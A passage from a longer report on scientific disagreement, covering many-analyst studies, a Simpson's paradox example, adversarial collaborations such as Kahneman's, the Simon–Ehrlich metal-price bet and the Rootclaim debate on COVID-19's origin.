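Researchers who analyse the data themselves should find it easier to agree, at least about what the data show, than survey respondents, who often know little about a policy and have no reason to study it. *Many-analyst studies* test this. The organisers give many teams the same data set and question, have them work independently, and measure how much their answers differ. Since the data are identical, the answers can differ only because of what the teams did with them. Dube and Clemens and colleagues also got different results from the same employment records, but a few papers aren't enough to show whether such a difference is unusual.

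### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs, where available.

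The organisers expressed each result as an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for one with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players got significantly more red cards, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Nine found no significant difference, and none found that lighter-skinned players got significantly more.

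Most of the teams were closer together than the range suggests. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lay between 1.0 and 1.5. The highest had a margin of error running from 0.11 to 78.66, so it provides almost no evidence. Still, a reader who saw only one analysis, picked at random, would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing no clear effect.

All the teams took account of how many games each player had played under each referee. They differed in which other variables they held fixed, such as the player's position, height or club, and used 21 different combinations. Neither the teams' expertise, their initial beliefs about referees, nor the ratings other analysts gave their methods explained why their estimates differed.

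The teams then discussed their results by email. One team leader noticed that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing. The data gave each player's club only at the time of collection, although his red cards could go back many years, so the teams argued about whether to include those variables. To check how much this mattered, the organisers asked the ten teams that had included them to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep. Team leaders' opinions on the main question were much closer together after the discussion than when they submitted their final analyses.

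By the end, 78 percent of the analysts agreed that darker-skinned players received more red cards and that the cause was unknown. They were much less willing to say that referee bias was the likely cause, because the data could not rule out differences in how the players behaved.

### Opposite conclusions from one table

Careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a state raises the minimum wage in some fast-food restaurants, and a year later researchers record which restaurants have cut staff, which have ordering kiosks, and which are in a district where a storm kept customers away for months.

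| Invented data | Covered by the law | Of these, cut staff | Not covered | Of these, cut staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With kiosks | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Without kiosks | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| Without kiosks, storm district | 0 | 0 | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| All restaurants | 100 | 34 (34%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |

Ana includes every restaurant. She finds that 34 percent of the covered restaurants cut staff, compared with 40 percent of the others, and concludes that the law did not cause job losses.

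Ben leaves out the storm district because the storm had nothing to do with the law. This removes 50 restaurants and 38 staff cuts from the uncovered group, leaving 22 cuts among 100 restaurants. Covered restaurants are now 12 percentage points more likely to have cut staff, so Ben concludes that the law caused job losses. Ana could object that some covered restaurants must have had bad luck too, perhaps from roadworks, and that Ben has not left those out.

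Carla also leaves out the storm district, but she controls for kiosks by analyzing restaurants with and without them separately. Covered restaurants cut staff less often in both groups. Among restaurants with kiosks, 40 percent of the covered ones cut staff, compared with 50 percent of the others. Among those without kiosks, the figures are 10 percent and 15 percent. Carla therefore reaches the opposite conclusion from Ben using the same 200 restaurants. This can happen because restaurants with kiosks cut staff more often whether or not the law covers them, and 80 percent of the covered restaurants have kiosks, compared with 20 percent of the others. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

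Whether Ben or Carla is right depends largely on why the chains installed the kiosks. If they did so before anyone proposed the law, the two groups of restaurants already differed, and Carla is right to adjust for that difference. If they bought the kiosks to avoid paying the higher wage, some of the job cuts that came with the kiosks are effects of the law, and Carla has left them out. Ruth and Owen's likelihoods differed because they disagreed about the same causal premise. The table can't show why the chains installed the kiosks, but the dates on the purchase orders might.

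### Immigration and support for social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) chose the broader question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams and gave them immigration figures and opinion surveys from 31 countries, some going back to 1985. Each team first reproduced results from an earlier study, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running any models.

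Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were not clearly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17 percent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

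The organisers recorded 107 features that the analyses of at least three teams had in common, such as the countries they included and the type of statistical model they used. These choices explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, attitudes and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2 percent, and about 95 percent remained unexplained. The teams also interpreted their numbers differently. The share of a team's own estimates that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

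Only the teams' choices could have made the estimates differ, so the low figure of 2.6 percent means that a list of common choices is a poor guide to the result, not that the choices were unimportant. One reason is that the effect of a choice can depend on the others. In the invented table, leaving out the storm district reverses the conclusion only for someone who ignores the kiosks.

Per Engzell thought the study made social science look worse than it is. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023), he pointed out that the teams could choose from at least two measures of immigration and six survey questions, on subjects from jobs to housing. They were therefore testing several hypotheses, so it would have been remarkable if their results had agreed. Much of the variation was between estimates from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier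 study. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to reproduce a situation social scientists often face, in which they have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not set out to find the best test of the hypothesis.

Both points can be right. If the hypothesis is vague, researchers who test it will answer different questions, and a reader who sees only their conclusions will think they disagree about the facts. Chalmers's method for verbal disputes would help here, because the teams could ask whether they still disagree about something narrower, such as support for public pensions in countries where the immigrant share of the population has risen.

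### Whether researchers' politics influenced their results

Analysts' politics might influence their choices, and so their results. Before the teams began, the organisers asked every researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these views and the results, but when Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the same 71 teams in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, they reported one.

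Each estimate was the change in support for social policy, in standard deviations, that a model predicted when immigration rose by one standard deviation. The raw averages were close together, at 0.014 for teams in favour of immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams against it. After adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. That gap is small in absolute terms, but because most estimates were near zero, it equals the distance from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. Among the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9 percent were significantly negative, compared with 2.8 percent of the pro-immigration teams'.

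Borjas and Breznau attributed 68 percent of the gap to combinations of five choices, including whether to measure immigrants as a share of the population or as a yearly flow, and whether to use the 2016 survey. They calculated the figure by giving each combination the average estimate of all the models that used it. But only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. If only one team used a combination, the average is just that team's result, so 68 percent may be too high.

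Borjas and Breznau explained the earlier finding of no link with a criticism that Ben might make of Carla. The earlier analysis had held the teams' modelling choices fixed, which conceals any effect that researchers' politics have on their results through those choices.

Two German sociologists, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2026), reproduced the new numbers but rejected the conclusion. Their paper, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traces the result to how Borjas and Breznau had coded the teams' disciplines. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, four teams were each alone in their category. An analysis that holds discipline fixed compares teams only with others in the same category, so those four had no influence on the estimated link between politics and results. Their 80 estimates went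 against the hypothesis, and the link was no longer significant once Auspurg and Brüderl included them. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the link was significant in only three, all using Borjas and Breznau's main choices. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found a link in 88 percent of them, using a looser standard of significance.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was false and that they saw no reason to correct their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also noted that Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and found none of them robust, and suggested that the critics might be biased themselves. That record is weak evidence of bias, because people tend to recheck studies they already doubt.

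The evidence that politics influenced these results is fragile whether or not the coding was a mistake. Only nine teams were against immigration, the raw averages hardly differ, and the adjusted gap depends on how one classifies disciplines. It is unclear which result a biased researcher would have wanted. A comment posted under the critical commentary points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes. But nine teams are too few to show that politics had no influence. Like the analysts of the invented table, the two sides disagree about which cases count and what to hold fixed. Anyone can now examine the four teams in question.

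### When both sides have true facts

In many-analyst studies, everyone works on the same question. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the policy analyst Daniel Sarewitz argued that the two sides in environmental disputes often rely on different sciences, which address different questions and give answers that are all true, so each side has its own body of relevant and legitimate facts.

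Genetically modified crops are one of Sarewitz's examples. A plant geneticist may show that a new variety needs less insecticide, and an ecologist may show that its genes spread to wild plants nearby. Both can be right. A supporter of the crop will cite the geneticist and an opponent will cite the ecologist, and each can fund more of the research they prefer. The added facts don't bring a decision any closer, because the two sides disagree about how much a change in wild plants matters compared with cheaper or cleaner farming. In *Science and Environmental Policy*, Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity". He thought nature is too complicated for any one scientific description to be the correct one for policy.

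Sarewitz compared such controversies with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on a few hundred disputed votes in Florida. The number of valid votes was in principle a factual matter, but a Supreme Court ruling, rather than a better count, ended the contest. He recommended making the disputes about values central to political debate instead of waiting for research to settle them.

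Sarewitz's argument counts against the sufficiency claim. Two people could accept every finding of both the geneticist and the ecologist and still argue about which findings matter, perhaps without realizing it. The argument also gives them a reason to discuss values before all the facts are known. But Sarewitz chose controversies that had already lasted a long time, so his cases don't show how often research prolongs a dispute. Research sometimes helps to end one, as it did in 1987, when governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after scientists had identified the danger. A defender of Sarewitz could answer that substitutes for the chemicals were within reach, so fewer people stood to lose.

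Separating values from facts may also be difficult. In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) accepted Putnam's argument that nobody can do this cleanly, but added that admitting it does little to produce practical alternatives.

### What narrows the spread

Researchers who want to reduce disagreement among analysts through better procedures often recommend *preregistration*, which means publishing an analysis plan before seeing the results. This stops researchers from trying several methods and reporting the one they like best, but it does not make different people choose the same plan. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that it would not have prevented the spread of results in their study. The teams in the immigration study submitted plans in advance, and no two arrived at the same set of results.

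Sharing code exposes mistakes and makes it easier to see why results differ. When the organisers of the immigration study reran the teams' code, they found errors that changed some teams' results and conclusions. Auspurg and Brüderl could trace their disagreement with Borjas and Breznau to four teams because they had first reproduced the original numbers.

Researchers can also agree on the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate. Without that agreement, each could give a correct answer to a different question. Ben and Carla, for example, might agree to estimate the law's total effect on staff cuts, including cuts that happened because the law led chains to buy kiosks. They would then know that the reason for the purchases matters, and could look for the dates.

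The best test of how much standard procedures help comes from economics. For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Portner, Gallegos and a large group of co-authors had 146 teams estimate the effect of the same policy three times. The teams first had few restrictions, then followed a shared research design, and finally used that design with data the organisers had cleaned. The researchers measured the spread of the estimates by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half.

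| Stage | Spread of the estimates (percentage points) | Spread of the sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Few restrictions | 3.1 | 295,187 |
| Shared design | 4.0 | 29,144 |
| Shared design and cleaned data | 2.4 | About 0 |

The shared design made the teams' samples much more alike but did not bring their estimates closer together, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. Giving the teams cleaned data did narrow the spread of estimates, but the final spread was still only about a quarter smaller than the first. Cleaning includes deciding which records to keep and how to define each variable, and published papers often mention these decisions only briefly. The narrowing does not show that the teams got closer to the truth, since they would all have inherited any mistake the organisers made in cleaning the data.

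How much analysts disagree depends on the kind of research. The football and immigration studies used complicated data on contested topics, so they may overstate the usual level of disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reported a broader test, in which 457 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published studies. At least five people independently checked one claim from each study. In 74 percent of the 504 reanalyses, they reached the same conclusion as the original study. In 24 percent they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2 percent they found an effect in the opposite direction.

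The researchers agreed much less about the size of the effects. Where the organisers could compare sizes, only 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. All the reanalysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. These figures may make published research look more reliable than it is, because the organisers left out studies whose results they could not reproduce, and the reanalysts knew what the original authors had concluded.

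Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments, but in fewer than a third of the observational studies. Random assignment probably explains part of the difference. If a state had randomly chosen which restaurants had to pay the higher wage, the two groups would have started with about the same share of kiosks, and Ben and Carla would have had less to disagree about. But as Friedman noted, social scientists can rarely run such experiments.

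## Opponents who agree on a test, a bet or a judge

The teams in the many-analyst studies worked separately and found out only afterwards how far apart their answers were. People who already know they disagree can start by agreeing on what would settle the question. They can design a study together, bet on a figure that neither of them controls, or let a judge decide. They only have to agree on the procedure, and they may still disagree about what its result means.

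### The rules of adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents jointly design and publish a study that tests their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted it to replace the usual exchange of critiques and replies in journals. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out rules for it, adapted from a protocol of his:

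1. A researcher who is tempted to attack a rival's paper should consider proposing a joint study instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. They agree on the details of a first study. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least a little, and says in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
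3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study repeats that work.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
5. Everyone signs a single article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and opponents who still disagree add separate discussions of a fixed length.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other pulls out.
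7. They work to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

Opponents write down their predictions because people misremember what they expected. A researcher also cannot easily explain away a result that she said in advance would change her mind. Mellers and her co-authors believed their method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) conceded that Edwin Locke had already run a similar project with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

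The dispute behind the 2001 article was about how people judge a fictional woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people make this mistake because Linda resembles their picture of a feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording misled them. When asked how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some people might count everyone who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two.

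Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read that way. He predicted that the mistake would then disappear, while Kahneman expected it to remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and different groups saw different descriptions.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one other category to judge | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories |
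|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then asked for a version in which people judged only the description, and his own prediction held. Kahneman asked for a version in which people also ranked and estimated several other categories, and people made the mistake again. Each extra experiment favoured the man who proposed it, and nobody had expected the other categories to matter so much.

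Kahneman and Hertwig never agreed on an explanation. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments conclusively refuted Hertwig's account of the wording, while Hertwig thought it too early to say that wording played no part. But Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people do not judge by resemblance, and Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake. They also agreed on a new question, which was how comparing Linda with other categories changes people's judgments. Mellers and colleagues argued that a collaboration can succeed without theoretical agreement if it produces surprising results and testable hypotheses. Later work supported Kahneman on the original point. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 for *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found that people made the mistake with Linda,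 and they found no support for the explanation from ambiguous wording.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman's best-known collaboration with an opponent came closer to a full resolution. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the conflict together, with Mellers as facilitator, and published the outcome in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

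The two studies had measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a telephone poll that asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt emotions such as enjoyment or sadness during much of the previous day. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones, usually three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

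Before looking for an explanation, Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that they had been trying to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's method was better. They therefore accepted that average happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income goes with about the same gain. But they also agreed that the levelling-off Kahneman and Deaton had found was robust and that a good enough study should reproduce it, so both patterns had to be present in Killingsworth's data. They guessed that the levelling-off was confined to an unhappy minority. The guess was correct, though by their own account the reasoning behind it later proved flawed.

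Adjusted for inflation, the earlier threshold was at most $97,000, so they divided Killingsworth's participants at $100,000 and compared the slope of happiness against income on either side. At the 15th percentile of happiness (the level that 15 percent of people in an income band fall below), the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is not clearly different from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Near the top of the happiness range, the slope became steeper above $100,000, which neither side had anticipated.

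These patterns can combine into a straight line, as an invented example shows. Suppose that above $100,000, each doubling of income adds nothing to the happiness of the least happy fifth of people, one point to that of the middle three-fifths, and two points to that of the happiest fifth. The average gain is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 point. If everybody also gains one point per doubling below $100,000, the graph of average happiness has no bend, even though the line for the least happy fifth stops rising at $100,000.

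The collaborators could then explain both errors. Among people with high incomes, the average score for positive feelings in the telephone poll was 89 percent of the maximum. Its questions could identify miserable people but couldn't separate the contented from the delighted, much as a dementia test that most healthy people pass can't show which of them are cleverer. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore measured unhappiness but described it as happiness. Killingsworth had plotted only averages and never checked whether income had the same relationship to happiness for everyone.

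This is the section's clearest case of opponents who both changed their beliefs for a stated reason. The conditions were favourable. The two findings turned out to be compatible, one side had data detailed enough to show both, and Killingsworth and colleagues admitted they were lucky that the two studies matched so closely. They reanalysed existing data and refined the details over many versions, so a new sample would be a stricter test. Deaton did not take part, and they warn readers not to assume that he endorses the paper.

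Readers who accept all the agreed figures can still disagree about whether a better-paid job is worth longer hours. The overall relationship is weak, since typical people on $15,000 and on $250,000 differ by only about five points on a 100-point scale. The study also compares different people instead of following anyone whose pay rose.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium followed the rules more strictly and on a larger scale, but its results were less clear. It tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to the *global neuronal workspace theory* of Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex at the front playing a central part. According to Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, consciousness is the capacity of a network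 to influence itself as a whole, and the network responsible probably lies mainly towards the back of the brain.

For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the experiment, the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome, and they put all of this on public record. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for between half a second and a second and a half, while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

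| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly distinguished which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded to the appearance but generally not to the disappearance |
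| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise kinds of object, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory, though a later exploratory one fitted the workspace theory better |

Each theory had failed a test that its own supporters had approved. The two camps and the neutral researchers still wrote separate discussions, and the neutral group declined to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory counted the first two results as confirmation, although the plan had classed the first as not critical to their theory. They attributed the missing synchrony largely to sparse coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The neutral researchers accepted that this might be the reason, but replied that nobody had yet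 tested the prediction under better conditions.

The advance agreement could not prevent this dispute, because the predictions depended on more than each theory's abstract core, which concerns broadcasting or integrated information. They also depended on a separate proposal about which parts of the brain are responsible for consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues could test only the proposals about the brain, and they pointed out that a theorist can revise one of those and keep the core. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same point in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), calling this a pity but necessary for comparing the theories at all.

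Other theories share some of the tested predictions. Several also locate conscious content at the back of the brain, so confirming that prediction does not favour Tononi's theory over them. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that such a test challenges a type of prediction and may leave the theories behind it hard to tell apart. In Bayesian terms, a result does little to separate two theories that give it about the same probability.

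Outsiders disputed whether the test had been worth running. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 experts signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau, who helped to write the letter and has his own theory, saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. Seth thought the most one could hope for was that people outside the two camps would change their minds. Koch, Tononi and other researchers have since joined a further round. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe how they will test the theories in monkeys and mice, which allow much denser recording.

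The opponents in this dispute accept the measurements but disagree about what follows from them. They have still made progress by one of this report's criteria, because they have identified the question that divides them, which is whether the synchrony is absent from the brain or the electrodes failed to detect it. Denser recordings could answer that.

### Agreeing on a number but not on its meaning

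Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or rigidity is greatest at the extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought all three camps together. The collaborators listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and discarded every one that any of them objected to. The only measure left was how far people revise a belief after seeing evidence for it.

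In two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, participants rated political statements such as "The U.S. economy performs better under Democratic presidents than under Republican presidents", read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. Each statement had a counterpart that favoured the other side. Most people moved towards the evidence. On a scale of change from −100 to 100, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and those who were one standard deviation more extreme in either direction moved 1 to 1.5 points less. Some measures of conservatism were not linked to how far people moved.

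All the collaborators accepted these figures and agreed that both camps would see them as support. Believers in conservative rigidity would point out that the differences mostly ran in the predicted direction, and believers in symmetry that they were close to zero. The group had deliberately not set in advance how large an effect had to be to count. If it had, one camp might have had to concede, though the two camps might also have failed to agree on a number. They still disagree about how big a difference must be to matter, and more data of the same kind will not settle that. Bowes and colleagues suggest asking instead when ideology predicts rigidity. Their result covers only the measure that nobody vetoed, and a researcher who defines rigidity as a need for certainty could reasonably say that it doesn't address her claim.

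Much of the work in such projects is finding out what each side believes. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes giving part of that work to large language models. The dispute was about people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. The models extracted the competing claims from the published debate, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. In two preregistered experiments, people did overestimate more when the group was also a minority where they lived, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare the method with collaboration without AI, so it is unknown how much the models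 contributed to that convergence.

### The bet on metal prices

A bet needs less cooperation than a joint study because the two sides only have to agree on a number, a date and a payment. The most famous bet was between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine, and the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful. Simon challenged his critics to name any raw material and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that its price would fall.

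Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted Simon's bet in 1980. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. If the total had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's group would pay. Simon took the greater risk, since the total could fall by at most $1,000 but could rise by any amount.

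The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Together they were now worth about $424 in 1980 money, so in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Nobody disputed the result, and neither man changed his view. Simon took it as confirmation and offered to bet again for more money. Ehrlich said it meant nothing, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well so far as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon declined because these trends measured the state of the environment, and his claim was about human welfare. He preferred to bet on things like life expectancy, and the two sides could no longer agree on a fair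 measure of their disagreement.

Simon was also lucky with the decade. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won in a little over 60 percent of them. This doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either, because the periods overlap so heavily (1980 to 1990 shares nine years with 1981 to 1991) that a century contains only about ten separate trials. The winner also depends on how prices are measured. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy measured them by how long people had to work to buy the metals, and concluded that Simon would have won in most decades.

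The bet settled whether these five metals would cost more in 1990. How much the result supported either wider theory depends on how probable each theory made it, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone in 1980 was undecided between Simon and Ehrlich. If she thought a fall in prices had a probability of 0.8 on Simon's theory and 0.3 on Ehrlich's, the actual fall should have raised her confidence in Simon from 50 percent to about 73 percent. If she thought that recessions and new mines outweigh any long-term trend over ten years, she might have given probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and her confidence should then have risen only to 55 percent.

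Simon and Ehrlich never wrote down how far losing their bet would change their minds, so each was free afterwards to say how much the result mattered. Kahneman's rule about recording interpretations in advance addresses this problem. Bettors could follow it by stating, when they place the bet, how much they would change their views if they lost.

Some bets are about the state of a field instead of a price. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that researchers would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded on stage in New York in 2023. No published figure could decide the bet, so settling it depended on the loser being honest about how little the field had established.

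### The debate on the origin of COVID-19

When no forthcoming figure will settle a dispute, opponents can ask a judge to decide it. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses Bayesian calculations to estimate the answers to disputed questions. It had concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, and it offered to stake $100,000 on a debate with anyone who disagreed. Peter Miller, who had studied the subject independently, accepted and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals.

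The two sides agreed on two judges, Will Van Treuren, who had a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. The sides debated on video in three sessions, which together lasted more than 15 hours. One session dealt mainly with the early cases and the Huanan market in Wuhan, another with the virus's genome, and the last with how to combine the evidence. The judges could question both sides, and each wrote a decision. In early 2024 both judges decided in favor of Miller, who won the money.

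Most of the argument was about what the agreed facts indicated. Both sides knew that many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Miller argued that this would be a remarkable coincidence if the virus had escaped from a laboratory elsewhere in a city of more than ten million people. Wilf replied that a crowded market is a likely place for any outbreak to spread quickly and be noticed. They also agreed that the virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells and is absent from the virus's closest known relatives. Rootclaim took this as a sign of engineering because an American research group and its partners in Wuhan had proposed work on such sites in 2018. Miller answered that the site doesn't look like one an engineer would have designed.

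Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote a long account of the debate on his blog, compared the final odds of six people, including the debaters and the judges. The highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. Without Miller's figure, which was extreme and perhaps not entirely serious, the ratio was still about 10⁷. Among the people who had not debated, the estimates differed by a factor of about 50.

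Modest disagreements can produce differences of this size because the method multiplies likelihood ratios. If two people's ratios differ by a factor of 3 on each of ten pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given the hypothesis. For example, if health officials looked for early cases mainly around the market, every pattern in those cases has the same flaw, and someone who treats each pattern as independent evidence counts that flaw several times.

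Very large ratios are also fragile because a small doubt about the data can greatly weaken the evidence, much as it did in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Suppose that the market cases are certain given a natural origin and have a probability of 1 in 10,000 given a laboratory leak. The ratio is then 10,000 to 1. But if there is a 1 percent chance that biased searching would have produced the same pattern after a leak, the probability of those cases given a leak rises to about 0.0101, and the ratio falls about a hundredfold, to roughly 99 to 1.

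After the verdict, Rootclaim paid but still thought a laboratory origin more likely. It blamed the judges for mishandling probabilities, and the live format for rewarding quick recall of details. Stevenson's union and company could likewise still disagree after arbitration. But the debate showed other people which ratios the two sides disagreed about most.

Official bodies have also continued to disagree. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals. The group did not rule out a laboratory origin, and said China had not supplied the information needed to examine that hypothesis properly. A record from the laboratory or a sample from an infected animal could still settle the dispute,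 which the judges could not do, if both sides trusted where it came from.

### Who agrees to a test, and on which questions

Everyone in these cases volunteered. Someone who agrees to work with a rival for years probably already thinks the rival is honest and competent, and may be readier than most to admit a mistake. Kahneman spent much of his career promoting the method. So the convergence on income may be due as much to the people as to the rules. To separate these effects, researchers would have to recruit many pairs of willing opponents, randomly assign half of them to collaborate and the rest to exchange critiques as usual, and then compare how much the views in each group changed. Even that would reveal little about people who refuse to take part, such as a vaccine sceptic who believes that scientists falsify their records.

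Failures are also harder to find than successes. A collaboration that breaks down over the design may produce no paper, and a bet whose terms the two sides couldn't agree on is unlikely to be written about. These few prominent cases therefore cannot show how often an invitation to test a dispute succeeds.

Few people can bet $100,000 on a debate, and those who can may have more money or confidence than knowledge. Someone who expects society to collapse also has little reason to bet on it, since the winnings would be worthless by the time they were paid. Refusing to bet is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts their own forecast.

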